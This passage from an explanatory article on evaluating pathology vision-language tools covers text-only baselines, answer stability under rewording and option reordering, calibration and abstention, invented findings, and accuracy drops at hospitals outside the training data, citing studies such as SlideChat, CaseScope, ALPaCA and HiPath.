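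Even those comparisons are indirect evidence. A model may attend to the right region and still take its answer from the text. It may also pick up a finding from a patch elsewhere in the image, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the answer changes, which also works for commercial tools whose attention weights aren't available.

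### Filtering out questions that need no image

To make a harder test, the PathBind team started with 13,139 questions from the five public sets. They removed those that both GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro answered correctly without the image, which left 8,590. They then tried these on five other language models and dropped every question that at least three got right. Two pathologists reviewed the remaining 6,356, with a senior colleague settling disagreements. They removed near-duplicates, vague questions and images that contained the answer as text, and selected the best 1,500.

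The team added 600 questions about images from a private teaching atlas. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and was instructed to make the image the only way to tell the options apart. The pathologists then reviewed the questions.

The image gain on the combined set was larger for most models in the table, but it hardly changed for Gemini-3-Pro. The two commercial models' text-only scores are also higher than the filter should allow. The filter removed every question that both had answered correctly without the image, so at most one of them should be right on any remaining question. Their text-only scores on the 1,500 filtered questions should therefore add up to no more than 100%, but they were 55.1% and 49.8%, which add up to 104.9%. Either many answers changed between runs or the filter didn't work as described. In either case, strong models can still answer many of the questions correctly without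 the image.

Using a private atlas did not prevent models from answering questions without the images either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general model, scored about 50% on the atlas questions without the images, twice the chance level, although it scored only 23% on the filtered public questions. It can't have memorized atlas questions that were written after its release, so it must have inferred answers from the wording. The atlas's diagnosis questions were an exception. Gemini-3-Pro scored 36.7% on them without the image and 79.2% with it, the largest gain from adding images in the study.

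A hospital that has a language model write questions from its own reports could have the same problem. *Automated Report-Derived Oncology VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used this method with radiology reports. On questions about lung CT scans from a private archive, GPT-5 scored 66.2% with an image from the scan and 68.8% with a blank image. On liver CT, it scored 40.6% with the image and 15.9% without. The results differed even though both sets came from the same institution and question-writing process, so each type of question needs its own text-only run.

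### SlideChat scored the same without the slide

SlideChat's results on whole slides are the clearest failure so far. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang and colleagues gave it 1,227 multiple-choice questions from SlideBench about TCGA slides. It answered 74.82% correctly with the slide and 74.41% without it, a difference of five questions. It scored about the same when given a different slide, even on questions about grade and stage.

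The researchers then gave the questions, without the slides, to the original Qwen2.5-7B, the language model SlideChat was built on. It scored 43.52%, barely above the 40.7% for always choosing the most common answer letter. SlideChat's training therefore added about 31 points that did not depend on seeing the slide.

Training can unintentionally teach a model to answer from the question's wording instead of the image. If the wording already predicts the reference answer, the model can reduce its errors by learning the wording, and training does little to push it toward the harder task of finding the evidence among thousands of patches. Test questions by the same author have the same patterns, so learning those patterns also helps the model on the test. SlideChat was in this position because GPT-4 wrote both its training questions and the SlideBench questions used to test it.

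Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, looked for such patterns. The correct option was the longest in 35% of SlideBench questions and 49% of WSI-Bench questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance for four options. Some questions contain the answer. One asked for the grade of a lung tumor "showing moderate differentiation", which is the definition of grade 2.

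Asadi and colleagues demonstrated the effect deliberately by training a small text-only language model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's held-out questions, the model scored higher than every commercial model they compared it with, and more than 10% higher than the radiologists' average.

WSI-LLaVA, another whole-slide model, scored a few points lower without the slide, a drop larger than sampling error. Its text-only score may also reflect memorized cases, because its training data includes 92.3% of the patients in SlideBench's TCGA questions.

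Both models became less accurate when Zhang and colleagues moved each option along by one position, which suggests that the models had partly learned which letters tend to be correct. When "none of the above" replaced the correct option, accuracy fell sharply for both models, and SlideChat fell below the 40.7% baseline. The next section covers full rotation of the options and rewording of the questions, which are tests of stability.

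The last result doesn't prove that the models ignored the slide, because a model that can read the tissue might still avoid "none of the above" if it has rarely seen that as a correct answer. Avoiding it is still a serious problem in practice. If a pathologist offers such a tool four possible diagnoses and the patient has a fifth, the tool will probably choose one of the four.

Slides do improve SlideChat's score in other settings. On SlideBench's biopsy questions, which come from outside TCGA, it scored 50.9% with the slide and 44.8% without. WSI-LLaVA scored 46.3% with the slide and 44.6% without. The patterns SlideChat learned in training were presumably less useful on these questions, so its text-only score was much lower and the slide made more difference.

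### Objections to the text-only test

One objection is that medical knowledge is a legitimate source of answers. Pathologists also consider how common a disease is at a given age and site, and a good tool should too. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the test on the biopsy questions, make this argument, so they keep text-solvable questions in their benchmark, CleanSlide.

I think the objection is right about knowledge that holds for real patients, but the frequencies in a question set depend on who wrote the questions.

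Qwen2.5-7B already had general medical knowledge and scored only 43.5% on the TCGA questions, so most of SlideChat's text-only score came from something other than that knowledge. Little of it carried over to the biopsies, where SlideChat's text-only score was 44.8%, not far above the 38% expected from guessing. An answer that comes from the text the pathologist typed gives the pathologist no independent evidence about the tissue.

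A second objection is that a model may guess well without an image and still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether a model ignored its image, so it compares answers with and without the image as a proxy. Gemini-3-Pro's 53.5% therefore doesn't mean that it ignored the image on those questions. Equal totals with and without the image can also hide changes, because a model may gain some correct answers from the image and lose as many others.

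If SlideChat had been reading the slides, its accuracy should have fallen when it was given slides from another patient. This makes the case against SlideChat much stronger than the case against Gemini-3-Pro, for which the PathBind team reported no such test.

The best version of this test uses pairs of real slides with opposite findings. Zhang and colleagues matched slides from different patients with the same type of cancer, treated at the same hospital, where one report recorded a finding such as necrosis (dead tissue) and the other recorded its absence. Both slides get the same question, so knowledge of the disease can't explain a correct change of answer. Even PairSlide, a model they trained on such pairs, gave the right answer for each slide in only 65.5% of the pairs where its answer changed, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some failures are unavoidable because the slide may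 not include a finding that the report records.

The same researchers also asked 17 models about metastases on 129 lymph node slides. They gave each model a blank image, the whole slide and a region that experts had marked as the lesion. Most models gave identical answers all three times.

### Newer models

Most of these results concern models that are no longer the strongest available, and the newer evidence is more mixed. PathoJev (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), released in October by the group behind PathBind, scored 75.9% on SlideBench's TCGA questions with the slide and 63.9% without it. The slide improved its score by 12 points, while SlideChat's score barely improved. On PathVQA's yes/no questions, PathoJev scored 94.6% with the image and 62.1% without it. Its training included questions from PathVQA and from SlideChat's training set, so its scores may not carry over to other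 questions, but the model clearly uses the images.

In *One state, many questions*, Ge and Qiu (2026) tested four recent general models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on 189 questions about 29 breast cancer slides. The models received a small picture of the whole slide and six patches from it. They scored between 58% and 66%, below the 67% they would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

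These models can recognize tissue, though. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol scored 0.97 and 0.91 at distinguishing patches with necrosis from patches without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a larger set of 1,393 slides, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the right cancer type out of 32 in 65.9% of cases, whereas always choosing the most common type would be right in 12%. But when asked whether a slide contained necrosis anywhere, it was right in 55.8% of cases, below the 66% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

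The difference probably depends on how much of the slide the model receives. Cancer type is visible in almost any patch of tumor, but necrosis may occupy only a few of some 14,000 patches, and the model was given only six. When the four models could instead query a specialized model that had processed the slide more fully, they answered 78% to 79% of the breast cancer questions correctly. A hospital that plans to use a general assistant on whole slides should therefore run these tests on whole slides, not on selected regions.

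## Test whether the answers are stable and whether the tool signals doubt

A tool that does use the image may still change its answer when someone rephrases the question or lists the options in another order. Average accuracy can hide this completely. Suppose that a tool diagnoses ten cases twice, with two wordings of the question that mean the same thing:

| Cases | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
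| 1–5 | Right | Right |
| 6–7 | Right | Wrong |
| 8–9 | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong, with a different diagnosis |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

Five of the ten patients get a different diagnosis under wording B, and only five get the right one under both wordings. Accuracy stays at 70% because two diagnoses change from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. A benchmark that includes each question only once cannot detect this.

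### How to measure stability

The test needs no new cases, only computing time and some help from a pathologist:

1. Repeat the identical question with the identical image several times, on different days.
2. Ask it in three to five other wordings that a pathologist accepts as equivalent.
3. If the question has options, move each one along a place and ask again, until every option has been in every position.
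4. For each of these, report the share of cases whose answer changed, and how many changes would affect treatment, such as benign to malignant.

The repeats show how much the answers vary when the input and settings stay the same. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Logit-Level Uncertainty Quantification in Vision-Language Models for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2026) describes a thorough version of this test, with 100 image patches, three prompts, 11 temperatures and 30 repeats of each combination, or 99,000 runs per model. A hospital only needs repeats at the temperature its tool will use.

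Even a temperature of zero, which should remove randomness, does not guarantee identical answers. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) sent 1,800 patches of bowel tissue to Google's medical model MedGemma in two sessions, with the same prompt and a temperature of zero. The answer changed for 54 patches (3.0%). On another 1,800 patches, no answers changed. The researchers concluded that conditions on the server had differed between sessions, but the server gave no version number that could explain how. If a rewording test on such a server finds that 3% of answers change, the new wording may not be the cause.

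The share of cases with a changed answer also depends on how many rewordings are tested. If each rewording independently changed 5% of answers, the answer would change at least once in 19% of cases over four rewordings and 37% over nine. Change rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies count changes in the same way.

### Rewording the question

In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang and colleagues reworded SlideBench questions for four models: SlideChat, the general models Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and a Qwen3 model that receives only text. They kept the slide, the content of the question and the correct answer the same. No model's accuracy changed by more than chance could explain, but 8% to 23% of answers changed. The figure reached 25% when they also varied the sentence introducing the question or added a line assigning the model a role. SlideChat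 was the most stable, yet a new introductory sentence alone changed a quarter of its answers.

Stable answers can still be wrong, since a tool that called every slide benign would be perfectly stable. SlideChat scored about the same without the slide, so it may be relatively stable only because it answers from the text. Sinhal and colleagues cite a more extreme example from Sadanandan and Behzadan, in which a medical model changed only 1.5% of its answers when questions were reworded but barely used the image. A stability result therefore means little unless the tool is also tested without the image.

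A diagnosis can also be worded in several ways. *PathLang* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording on nine models of a simpler kind, which compare an image with written descriptions and pick the closest match. Six pathologists checked the alternative descriptions, such as "Nodal metastatic carcinoma" and "Metastatic carcinoma involving lymph node". On five public slide collections, accuracy often rose or fell sharply when the wording changed.

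Averaging several descriptions did not reliably improve accuracy. On a four-way task of staging lymph nodes in breast cancer, averaging nine descriptions instead of using one picked at random raised the accuracy of one model, MUSK, from 27% to 60%, but cut that of another, PathGen-CLIP, from 30% to 8%.

These results don't transfer directly to question-answering tools. CONCH was one of the nine models, and SlideChat and PathoJev use it or its successor, but only to process images. Most of the nine were also poor at the tasks to begin with. The best scored 64% on the yes-or-no question of whether a lymph node slide contained metastasis. Models this weak probably score the possible answers almost equally on many slides, so a small change in wording can change the result.

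Such variants should be strictly equivalent in meaning. Cheng and colleagues give "Gleason pattern 4 prostate cancer" and "moderately differentiated adenocarcinoma with cribriform glands" as two ways to describe one finding. But cribriform glands are only one form of pattern 4, so a tool could reasonably treat the two descriptions differently.

### CaseScope: the same ten options in ten orders

The most detailed evidence on option order comes from CaseScope, which Zhang and colleagues released in November 2026. It has 436 cases from a teaching library for trainee pathologists and 800 from 88 published atlases. For each case, a model receives two to eight images of the tissue, ordered from low to high magnification, and is usually told which part of the body the tissue came from. The model chooses among ten diagnoses, including any classic look-alikes of the disease. Each question is run ten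 times, with the options reordered so that every diagnosis appears once under every letter.

On the teaching cases, the best of the 28 open models averaged 50.6% over the ten runs but was right in all ten for only 17.9% of cases. The best of the four proprietary models averaged 78.3% and was right in all ten for 61.7%. The researchers also counted how often each model chose the same diagnosis in all ten runs, right or wrong. This makes it possible to calculate each model's accuracy on cases where its answer held and on cases where it changed:

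| Model | Average accuracy | Right in all ten | Same answer in all ten | Accuracy where the answer held | Accuracy where it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.3% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 67.4% | 49.3% | 58.7% | 84% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.0% | 39.0% | 46.8% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 57.3% | 31.9% | 40.4% | 79% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open) | 50.6% | 17.9% | 21.6% | 83% | 42% |
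| Patho-R1-7B (open, pathology) | 36.2% | 7.1% | 11.7% | 61% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 30.2% | 10.6% | 21.8% | 49% | 25% |

For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the last two columns are 61.7 ÷ 67.2 = 92% and (78.3 − 61.7) ÷ (100 − 67.2) = 51%. A change of answer is therefore a useful warning. A hospital could run each question in several orders and flag the cases where the answers differ. This would not catch every mistake, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same wrong answer all ten times on 5.5% of cases.

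Some weak models mostly choose certain letters. LLaVA-Med, an early medical model, chose A in 54% of its answers. The proprietary models' most common letters accounted for only 10% to 12% of their answers, about what an even spread would give, so their answers probably change because similar diseases are hard to tell apart.

Their errors fit this explanation. In cases with a classic look-alike among the options, 33% to 45% of the proprietary models' wrong answers were look-alikes. The open models averaged 27%, compared with the 15% expected if errors were spread evenly. Choosing a look-alike suggests that a model has at least narrowed the diagnosis down, but a pathologist would presumably want help telling look-alikes apart.

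Some errors were more serious. When asked to sort lesions into non-neoplastic, benign, borderline and malignant, the proprietary models classed 10% to 34% of malignant or in situ lesions as non-neoplastic or benign. One open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, missed only 3.3%, but did so by calling 89.9% of the harmless lesions malignant or borderline.

On the atlas cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 68.5% accuracy and answered 49.1% of cases correctly in all ten runs. Answers were about as unstable on the atlas cases as on the teaching cases. For proprietary models, the share of cases answered correctly in all ten runs was 68% of average accuracy on teaching cases and 61% on atlas cases. For open models, it was 24% and 26%. CaseScope did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol, which may give more stable answers.

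### Calibration and abstention

Ideally, a tool would signal its own doubt. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a tool is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 answers that it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose that a tool answers 200 questions and states one of three confidence levels each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
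|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

This tool is overconfident at every level. The usual summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

(100 × 15 + 60 × 10 + 40 × 5) ÷ 200 = 11.5 percentage points

Abstention means the tool declines to answer, or passes the case to a person, when its confidence is below a threshold. The tool in the table is right on 72% of the 200 questions. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 95%, it answers half of them and gets 80% of those right. Developers should report the share of questions answered along with the accuracy, since a tool can look accurate by answering only the easiest questions.

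Abstention works only if a tool tends to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A low calibration error doesn't guarantee this. A tool that is right 72% of the time and always states 72% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is no help in finding its mistakes. The standard measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The tool in the table scores 0.62. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tests general models on medical images, uses both measures and warns that calibration error can be inadequate for severely overconfident models.

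### What pathology tools' confidence is worth

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the rewording experiment, also reviewed 51 pathology vision-language systems and found that none reported calibrated confidence. A few studies from the fall of 2026 have begun to address this omission.

Sinhal and colleagues asked MedGemma to sort patches of bowel tissue into nine types and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. It was right on 40.6% of 10,004 patches, but gave the same high confidence to 96% of them. The AUROC of its confidence scores was 0.50, which means they were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma-3, the general model from which Google developed MedGemma, was less accurate, at 35.5%, but its AUROC was 0.70. Medical training may have damaged the confidence signal, although Sinhal and colleagues could not confirm exactly which model versions the server was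 running.

The usefulness of a model's confidence depended as much on the prompt as on the model. MedGemma's confidence became useful with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave rules for separating similar tissues, but that prompt also produced the lowest accuracy of the five the researchers compared. They had chosen their main prompt for its accuracy, without looking at confidence. A hospital should therefore test confidence with the exact prompt that the product uses, and test it again if the developer changes the prompt.

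Agreement between answers was a better indicator of whether MedGemma was correct than the confidence it stated under the main prompt. The researchers asked about each patch with five different prompts and set aside the patches where the answers disagreed most. Averaged over all possible cutoffs, this raised accuracy on the remaining patches by 12 points, and by 11 points on patches from a separate group of patients. When the prompts differed only in wording, the gains were 10 and 5 points, and the 5-point gain could be due to chance.

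PathoJev, from Zhang and colleagues, computes a probability for each answer option instead of writing its confidence as text. On three whole-slide question sets, the smaller version's calibration error was only 2.0 to 6.7 points. But the model had trained on questions of the same kind, so these figures are weak evidence of its calibration on a hospital's own questions.

PathoJev's probabilities still help to identify mistakes. On SlideBench's TCGA questions, it was right 75.9% of the time overall and 83.2% on the 80% of questions where it was most confident. At those rates, if the 200 least confident answers out of 1,000 went to a pathologist, about 107 would be wrong and 93 right. The other 800 would still include about 134 errors, with nothing to mark them as doubtful.

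A tool's confidence seems to be least reliable on the cases where pathologists would most want help. In *SCALE* (2026), all eight pathology image models studied had markedly higher calibration error on cases where agreement among pathologists was low. These models classify images rather than answer questions, but the problem probably affects question-answering tools too. If half of a panel would reject the reference diagnosis, a tool's stated confidence of 95% is higher than the evidence supports.

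Abstention also can't make up for a model that is wrong too often. Sinhal and colleagues describe a study by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, who tested nine ways of estimating confidence on five open models. With errors limited to 20%, the best method was usable for about a quarter of radiology cases and almost no pathology cases.

### Invented findings

A tool may support its answer with findings that are not in the tissue, such as dividing cells. Researchers call this hallucination. Each token the tool generates depends on the ones before it, so once an answer contains the word "melanoma", the textbook features of melanoma become likely to follow, whether or not the image shows them. A wrong diagnosis can therefore come with a fluent, convincing explanation in which every finding fits the diagnosis.

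CaseScope tested models on statements about tissue architecture and cells in 195 teaching cases. Half the statements were true and half false, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The open models judged a median of 62.0% correctly, and seeing the images improved their accuracy by a median of only 3.4 points. The proprietary models judged 83.2% to 93.2% correctly, and the images added 10.2 to 19.5 points.

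Even the proprietary models' results don't prove that they detected the findings in the images. The true statements describe standard features of the labeled disease, and nobody marked where those features appear in the images. A model that recognized the disease could judge the statements using what it learned about the disease in training. On the atlas cases, where the statements came from the figure captions, the proprietary models judged 73.1% to 80.8% of the statements correctly, and including the images raised accuracy by at most 8.5 percentage points.

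A test is harder to pass from memory when it asks which of a case's images shows a finding. Zhang and colleagues asked this about 436 findings in the atlas cases. The proprietary models chose the right image under every ordering of the options for 39.9% to 61.5% of the findings. Naming the same image every time would score 31.5%, and only six of the 28 open models clearly beat that.

A hospital can do something similar by having a pathologist compare each finding in a sample of answers with the slide and mark it as present, absent or impossible to judge. This check is needed even when the diagnosis is right, because a correct answer can come with invented evidence. Written findings still have an advantage, as the paper on the rewording experiment points out, because a reader can check them, while a tool that outputs only a score can be wrong without showing any sign of it.

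### How strict to be

Requiring a correct answer under all ten rotations is a stricter standard than clinical use, where pathologists don't usually offer a tool ten possible diagnoses and don't ask ten times. The score also depends on the number of attempts. If a tool had an independent 95% chance of being right on each attempt, it would answer correctly every time in 60% of cases with ten attempts and in 81% with four. The all-ten score is therefore useful for comparing models on the same test, but it is not an estimate of how often a tool will be right in practice.

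Two pathologists who ask about the same slide in their own words should get the same diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues found that answers changed with the wording, and they call this instability disqualifying for clinical use. That seems right for a tool that drafts diagnoses, but it is too strict for one that answers questions about a region the pathologist is already examining, provided the pathologist knows that the answer may change.

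Developers can offer a fixed list of questions so that users never see the answer change with the wording. This only hides the problem, because other wordings would have been equally reasonable. When those wordings lead to different diagnoses, at most one is right, and the user cannot notice the disagreement.

A switch between benign and malignant matters much more than a switch between two subtypes with the same treatment, which may be harmless. Repeating the identical question can change a few answers, so requiring that no answer ever changes is unrealistic. A fair requirement is that rewording changes few additional answers, that almost none of the changes would affect treatment, and that the tool shows the pathologist when its answers disagree.

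## Measure what happens on hospital cases and with few local examples

A tool can read the image and give stable answers but still do worse at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. The slides there may look different, and the patients may have different diseases. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such differences between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Measuring the drop in accuracy requires testing the same tool on cases like those it was trained on and on cases from a hospital that supplied none of them. Few developers of question-answering tools have done this.

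### ALPaCA at two hospitals

The most direct evidence comes from ALPaCA, the whole-slide model that Gao and colleagues published in August 2026. They trained it on slides from TCGA and from GTEx, a public collection of mostly post-mortem normal tissue, with about 341,000 questions that GPT-4o wrote from the reports and notes. They first tested it on 337 cases kept out of training, then tested the same model on cases from patients in Xi'an, China, and Cambridge, England.

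| Test cases | Patients or cases | Closed questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA and GTEx, held out | 337 | 2,403 | 91.8% |
| Xi'an, kidney and stomach cancer | 20 | 100 | 82.0% |
| Cambridge, ovarian tumors | 10 | 79 | 77.2% |

ALPaCA's accuracy fell slightly less on hospital cases than the apparent 10 to 15 percentage points. All 30 hospital patients had tumors, so the fairer comparison is with its accuracy on the tumor questions in the held-out set, which was 90.2%.

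The questions changed along with the hospitals. GPT-4o wrote both the training questions and the held-out ones, the arrangement that let SlideChat do equally well without the slide. Pathologists wrote the closed hospital questions while looking at the slides, so any patterns ALPaCA had learned from GPT-4o's wording would have helped less. Some of the fall may therefore come from losing those hints rather than from reading tissue less well. But the hospital questions were easier in one respect, because pathologists who checked a sample of GPT-4o's questions found that about 11% could not be answered from the slide.

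Testing ALPaCA on the hospital questions without images would help to separate these explanations. Gao and colleagues ran supplementary text-only and random-image baselines, but the accuracies in the table are reported without subtracting those baselines. A hospital considering ALPaCA should ask specifically for the text-only score on the hospital questions.

Data-use rules kept GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 out of the hospital comparison. Of the remaining models, SlideChat did best on the Xi'an questions with 49%, and QwenVL-Plus scored 45%. MedGemma-4B answered "no" so often that it did worse than guessing on the true/false questions. In Cambridge, ALPaCA led the other models by at least 27 points. These wide margins are over models that are now old, and it is unknown how today's general assistants would do on the same patients.

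ALPaCA also answered 97 open questions about the Xi'an patients. GPT-4o marked 75 of the answers as at least partly correct, against 47 for the best rival. Two consultant pathologists reviewed open answers, but only those on the public cases. They looked at the slides and raised many of GPT-4o's marks on diagnosis questions, for example where ALPaCA had said "lung adenocarcinoma" and the reference answer named a subtype. They could see GPT-4o's marks, and each marked most cases alone, so their review doesn't show how closely independent experts would agree.

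Thirty patients are enough to show that ALPaCA beats SlideChat on cases like these and that its accuracy doesn't collapse outside TCGA, but not much more. The Cambridge patients have about eight questions each, and getting every question wrong for one patient would lower accuracy by 10 points, so the difference between 77% and 82% isn't meaningful. The cohorts cover only three organs and include no patients without tumors. Testing the tool on other organs and checking for false alarms would take a broader sample, such as DALPHIN's cases from several countries.

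### A larger test at a third hospital

*HiPath* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, with 749,000 cases from three Chinese hospitals. The model fills in the blanks of a report template, such as the diagnosis, the grade and the results of special stains. It picks each entry from a list of 304 terms, using image regions that pathologists have chosen. Users can't type questions to it, but each blank works much like a closed question. The model filled 68.9% of the blanks correctly after training on all three hospitals, and 65.5% when it was trained on two and tested on the third.

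A fall of 3.4 points is encouraging, although the comparison is imperfect. The third hospital treats women and children, and its cases cover 12 organ sites, compared with 38 to 41 at the other two. The 68.9% is the score for all three hospitals together. A fairer test would score the model on the third hospital's patients twice, with and without that hospital in the training data. The templates also came from the finished reports. Yuan and colleagues argue that a template reveals only which fields to fill, but a blank field for a grade seems a fairly strong hint that the case had something to grade.

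They also counted dangerous errors separately, a practice other developers should copy. An error was dangerous if it confused benign with malignant, was off by more than one grade or reversed a stain result. HiPath avoided such errors in 97.3% of blanks overall and 97.1% at the third hospital. The most common dangerous error was confusing chronic inflammation with dysplasia, a precancerous change.

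Chen and colleagues compared two older models on public and private cases using PathGLS, their automatic score for reports. The general model LLaVA's score fell from 0.80 on public cases to 0.74 on private ones, while the score of the pathology model Quilt-LLaVA fell only from 0.845 to 0.836. This is weak evidence about accuracy, since a report can score well on PathGLS and still give the wrong diagnosis.

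### What makes accuracy fall

Differences in staining are an obvious possible cause of errors on another hospital's slides, because laboratories use different dyes and timings, and the same tumor can look pinker at one than at another. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish 14 types of soft tissue tumor on slides stained at one English hospital. They tested the classifiers on new slides from that hospital and on 813 slides stained at 74 institutions, all scanned on one make of scanner. The classifiers used image encoders like those in question-answering tools. One was CONCH-v1.5, and ALPaCA uses an earlier version of it.

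| Encoder | One hospital's stain | 74 institutions | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6.2 |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6.3 |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | 9.7 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17.4 |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | 17.5 |
| ResNet50, an older general design | 82.1% | 46.6% | 35.5 |

So the choice of encoder matters a great deal. The table doesn't isolate the effect of staining, though, because the two columns come from different patients. Chai and colleagues controlled for this by sending slices of the same 14 tumors to 30 laboratories and scanning the resulting slides on three machines. When they mapped the vectors from UNI-v2 and TITAN, the slides didn't group by laboratory. UNI-v2's vectors did group partly by scanner, which suggests the scanner was a bigger problem than the laboratory for that encoder.

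To isolate the effect of the scanner, the researchers trained classifiers on the same slides scanned on three machines and tested them all on scans from one machine. Classifiers using CONCH-v1.5, Virchow and PRISM did noticeably worse when the training and test scans came from different machines, while those using TITAN and UNI-v2 declined little.

Some other tools perform almost the same on different scanners. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* describes a tumor-outlining model whose overlap with the reference outlines stayed between 82.9% and 84.6% on five scanners. *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer* trained models on TCGA and another public collection, then tested them on 289 cases from Erlangen, Germany. With the UNI encoder, the average AUROC for distinguishing molecular subtypes was 0.751 on one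 scanner and 0.755 on the other.

The Erlangen study also tested a popular remedy for staining differences, software that adjusts every slide to a standard color. With UNI, the software lowered the average AUROC from 0.761 to 0.688. If a vendor says that color correction solves the problem, the hospital should ask for results with and without it.

Adding some outside slides to the training data worked better. When Chai and colleagues added 121 slides from other laboratories to the 835 from their own, accuracy on the multi-institution test rose significantly for CONCH-v1.5, UNI-v2 and Path Foundation. It didn't change significantly for TITAN, Virchow and PRISM, whose accuracy had dropped less to begin with.

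The type of specimen may matter as much as its color, but its effect has been measured less. Some of the Cambridge slides in the ALPaCA test came from the fallopian tube or the omentum, a fold of fat in the abdomen to which ovarian cancer often spreads. TCGA's ovarian slides show only the primary tumor. Gao and colleagues attribute much of the drop in performance on the Cambridge slides to this difference and to TCGA's coarse labels for ovarian subtypes. That is plausible, but ten patients were too few to test it well.

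Case mix can lower a tool's average even if it recognizes each disease as well as before. HiPath was right on 70.2% of common terms, 44.4% of less common ones and 2.6% of rare ones. Common terms made up about nine tenths of its test. At a referral center where the shares were 60%, 30% and 10%, accuracy would be

0.60 × 70.2 + 0.30 × 44.4 + 0.10 × 2.6 = 55.7%

That is 13 points below HiPath's overall score, with no change in stain or scanner. SlideChat had a similar problem in the ALPaCA study. It did slightly better than the commercial models on TCGA tumors, but its accuracy dropped sharply on normal tissue, which was scarce in its training data.

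### Rare diagnoses

The 2.6% comes from only about 220 blanks, 0.2% of the total, spread across 136 rare terms, or fewer than two per term on average. That is too few to show which rare diseases HiPath recognizes, but it clearly misses most of them. It tended to choose a common look-alike, such as "adenocarcinoma" for a rare type of carcinoma. Yuan and colleagues tried three ways of giving rare terms more weight in training. These lowered scores on common terms by 2 to 5 points and raised scores on rare ones by at most 0.8 points.

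They conclude that rare diseases are hard mainly because they look like common ones, not because there are few examples. The sarcoma results make that doubtful. Soft tissue tumors are rare and easy to confuse, yet with about 60 training slides per diagnosis, most of the encoders got over 90% right on slides from the same hospital. Collecting more cases can add information that reweighting a handful of cases can't.

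Most developers don't report results on rare diseases. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 51 pathology systems and found only a few such results. One system, MR-PLIP, averaged 74.5% across 30 subtypes of brain tumor. Only KEEP was tested on childhood tumors, using 816 slides from a single hospital. A hospital should ask how many training cases a tool had for each diagnosis that matters locally, and treat the tool as untested on any diagnosis for which it had none.

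### Local wording and hospital signatures

Hospitals word the same diagnosis differently, and a tool may be tuned to one style. On PathLang's four-way lymph node task, Cheng and colleagues found that CONCH classified 62.9% of slides correctly with the main set of descriptions, but averaged only 32.3% with one of the nine variants picked at random. CONCH was probably assigning nearly every slide to one stage, since its score was very low when all four stages counted equally. The change in wording may only have changed which stage it chose most often.

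Old reports can also make a correct answer look wrong. GPT-4o marked some of ALPaCA's answers as errors, but the pathologists who reviewed them accepted them because disease names had changed. Current guidelines, for example, place medullary carcinoma of the breast within a broader category. An archive that goes back ten years will contain many outdated labels, so a pathologist should review disagreements before they are counted as the tool's errors.

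It's less clear how a different language affects accuracy. Yuan and colleagues found that PLIP and CONCH, two image encoders trained with English captions, got at most 14.6% right on the Chinese cases, while UNI2 got 30.6%. But that test used a simple classifier on only the image vectors, with no text, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of language.

TCGA images also carry recognizable signs of the hospital they came from, because each hospital cut, stained and scanned tissue in its own way. If one hospital sent mostly one kind of tumor, a model can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. This shortcut works on held-out TCGA patients from the same hospitals but fails at other hospitals. Splitting the data by patient doesn't prevent this, so developers have to split it by hospital, as Zhang and colleagues did for the encoders they tested.

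Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) measured how strong these signatures are in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*. Their test, MOSAIC, presents a reference patch and two candidates, one of the same tissue type from another institution and one of a different tissue type from the same institution. The model has to pick the candidate with the same tissue type, and guessing would succeed half the time.

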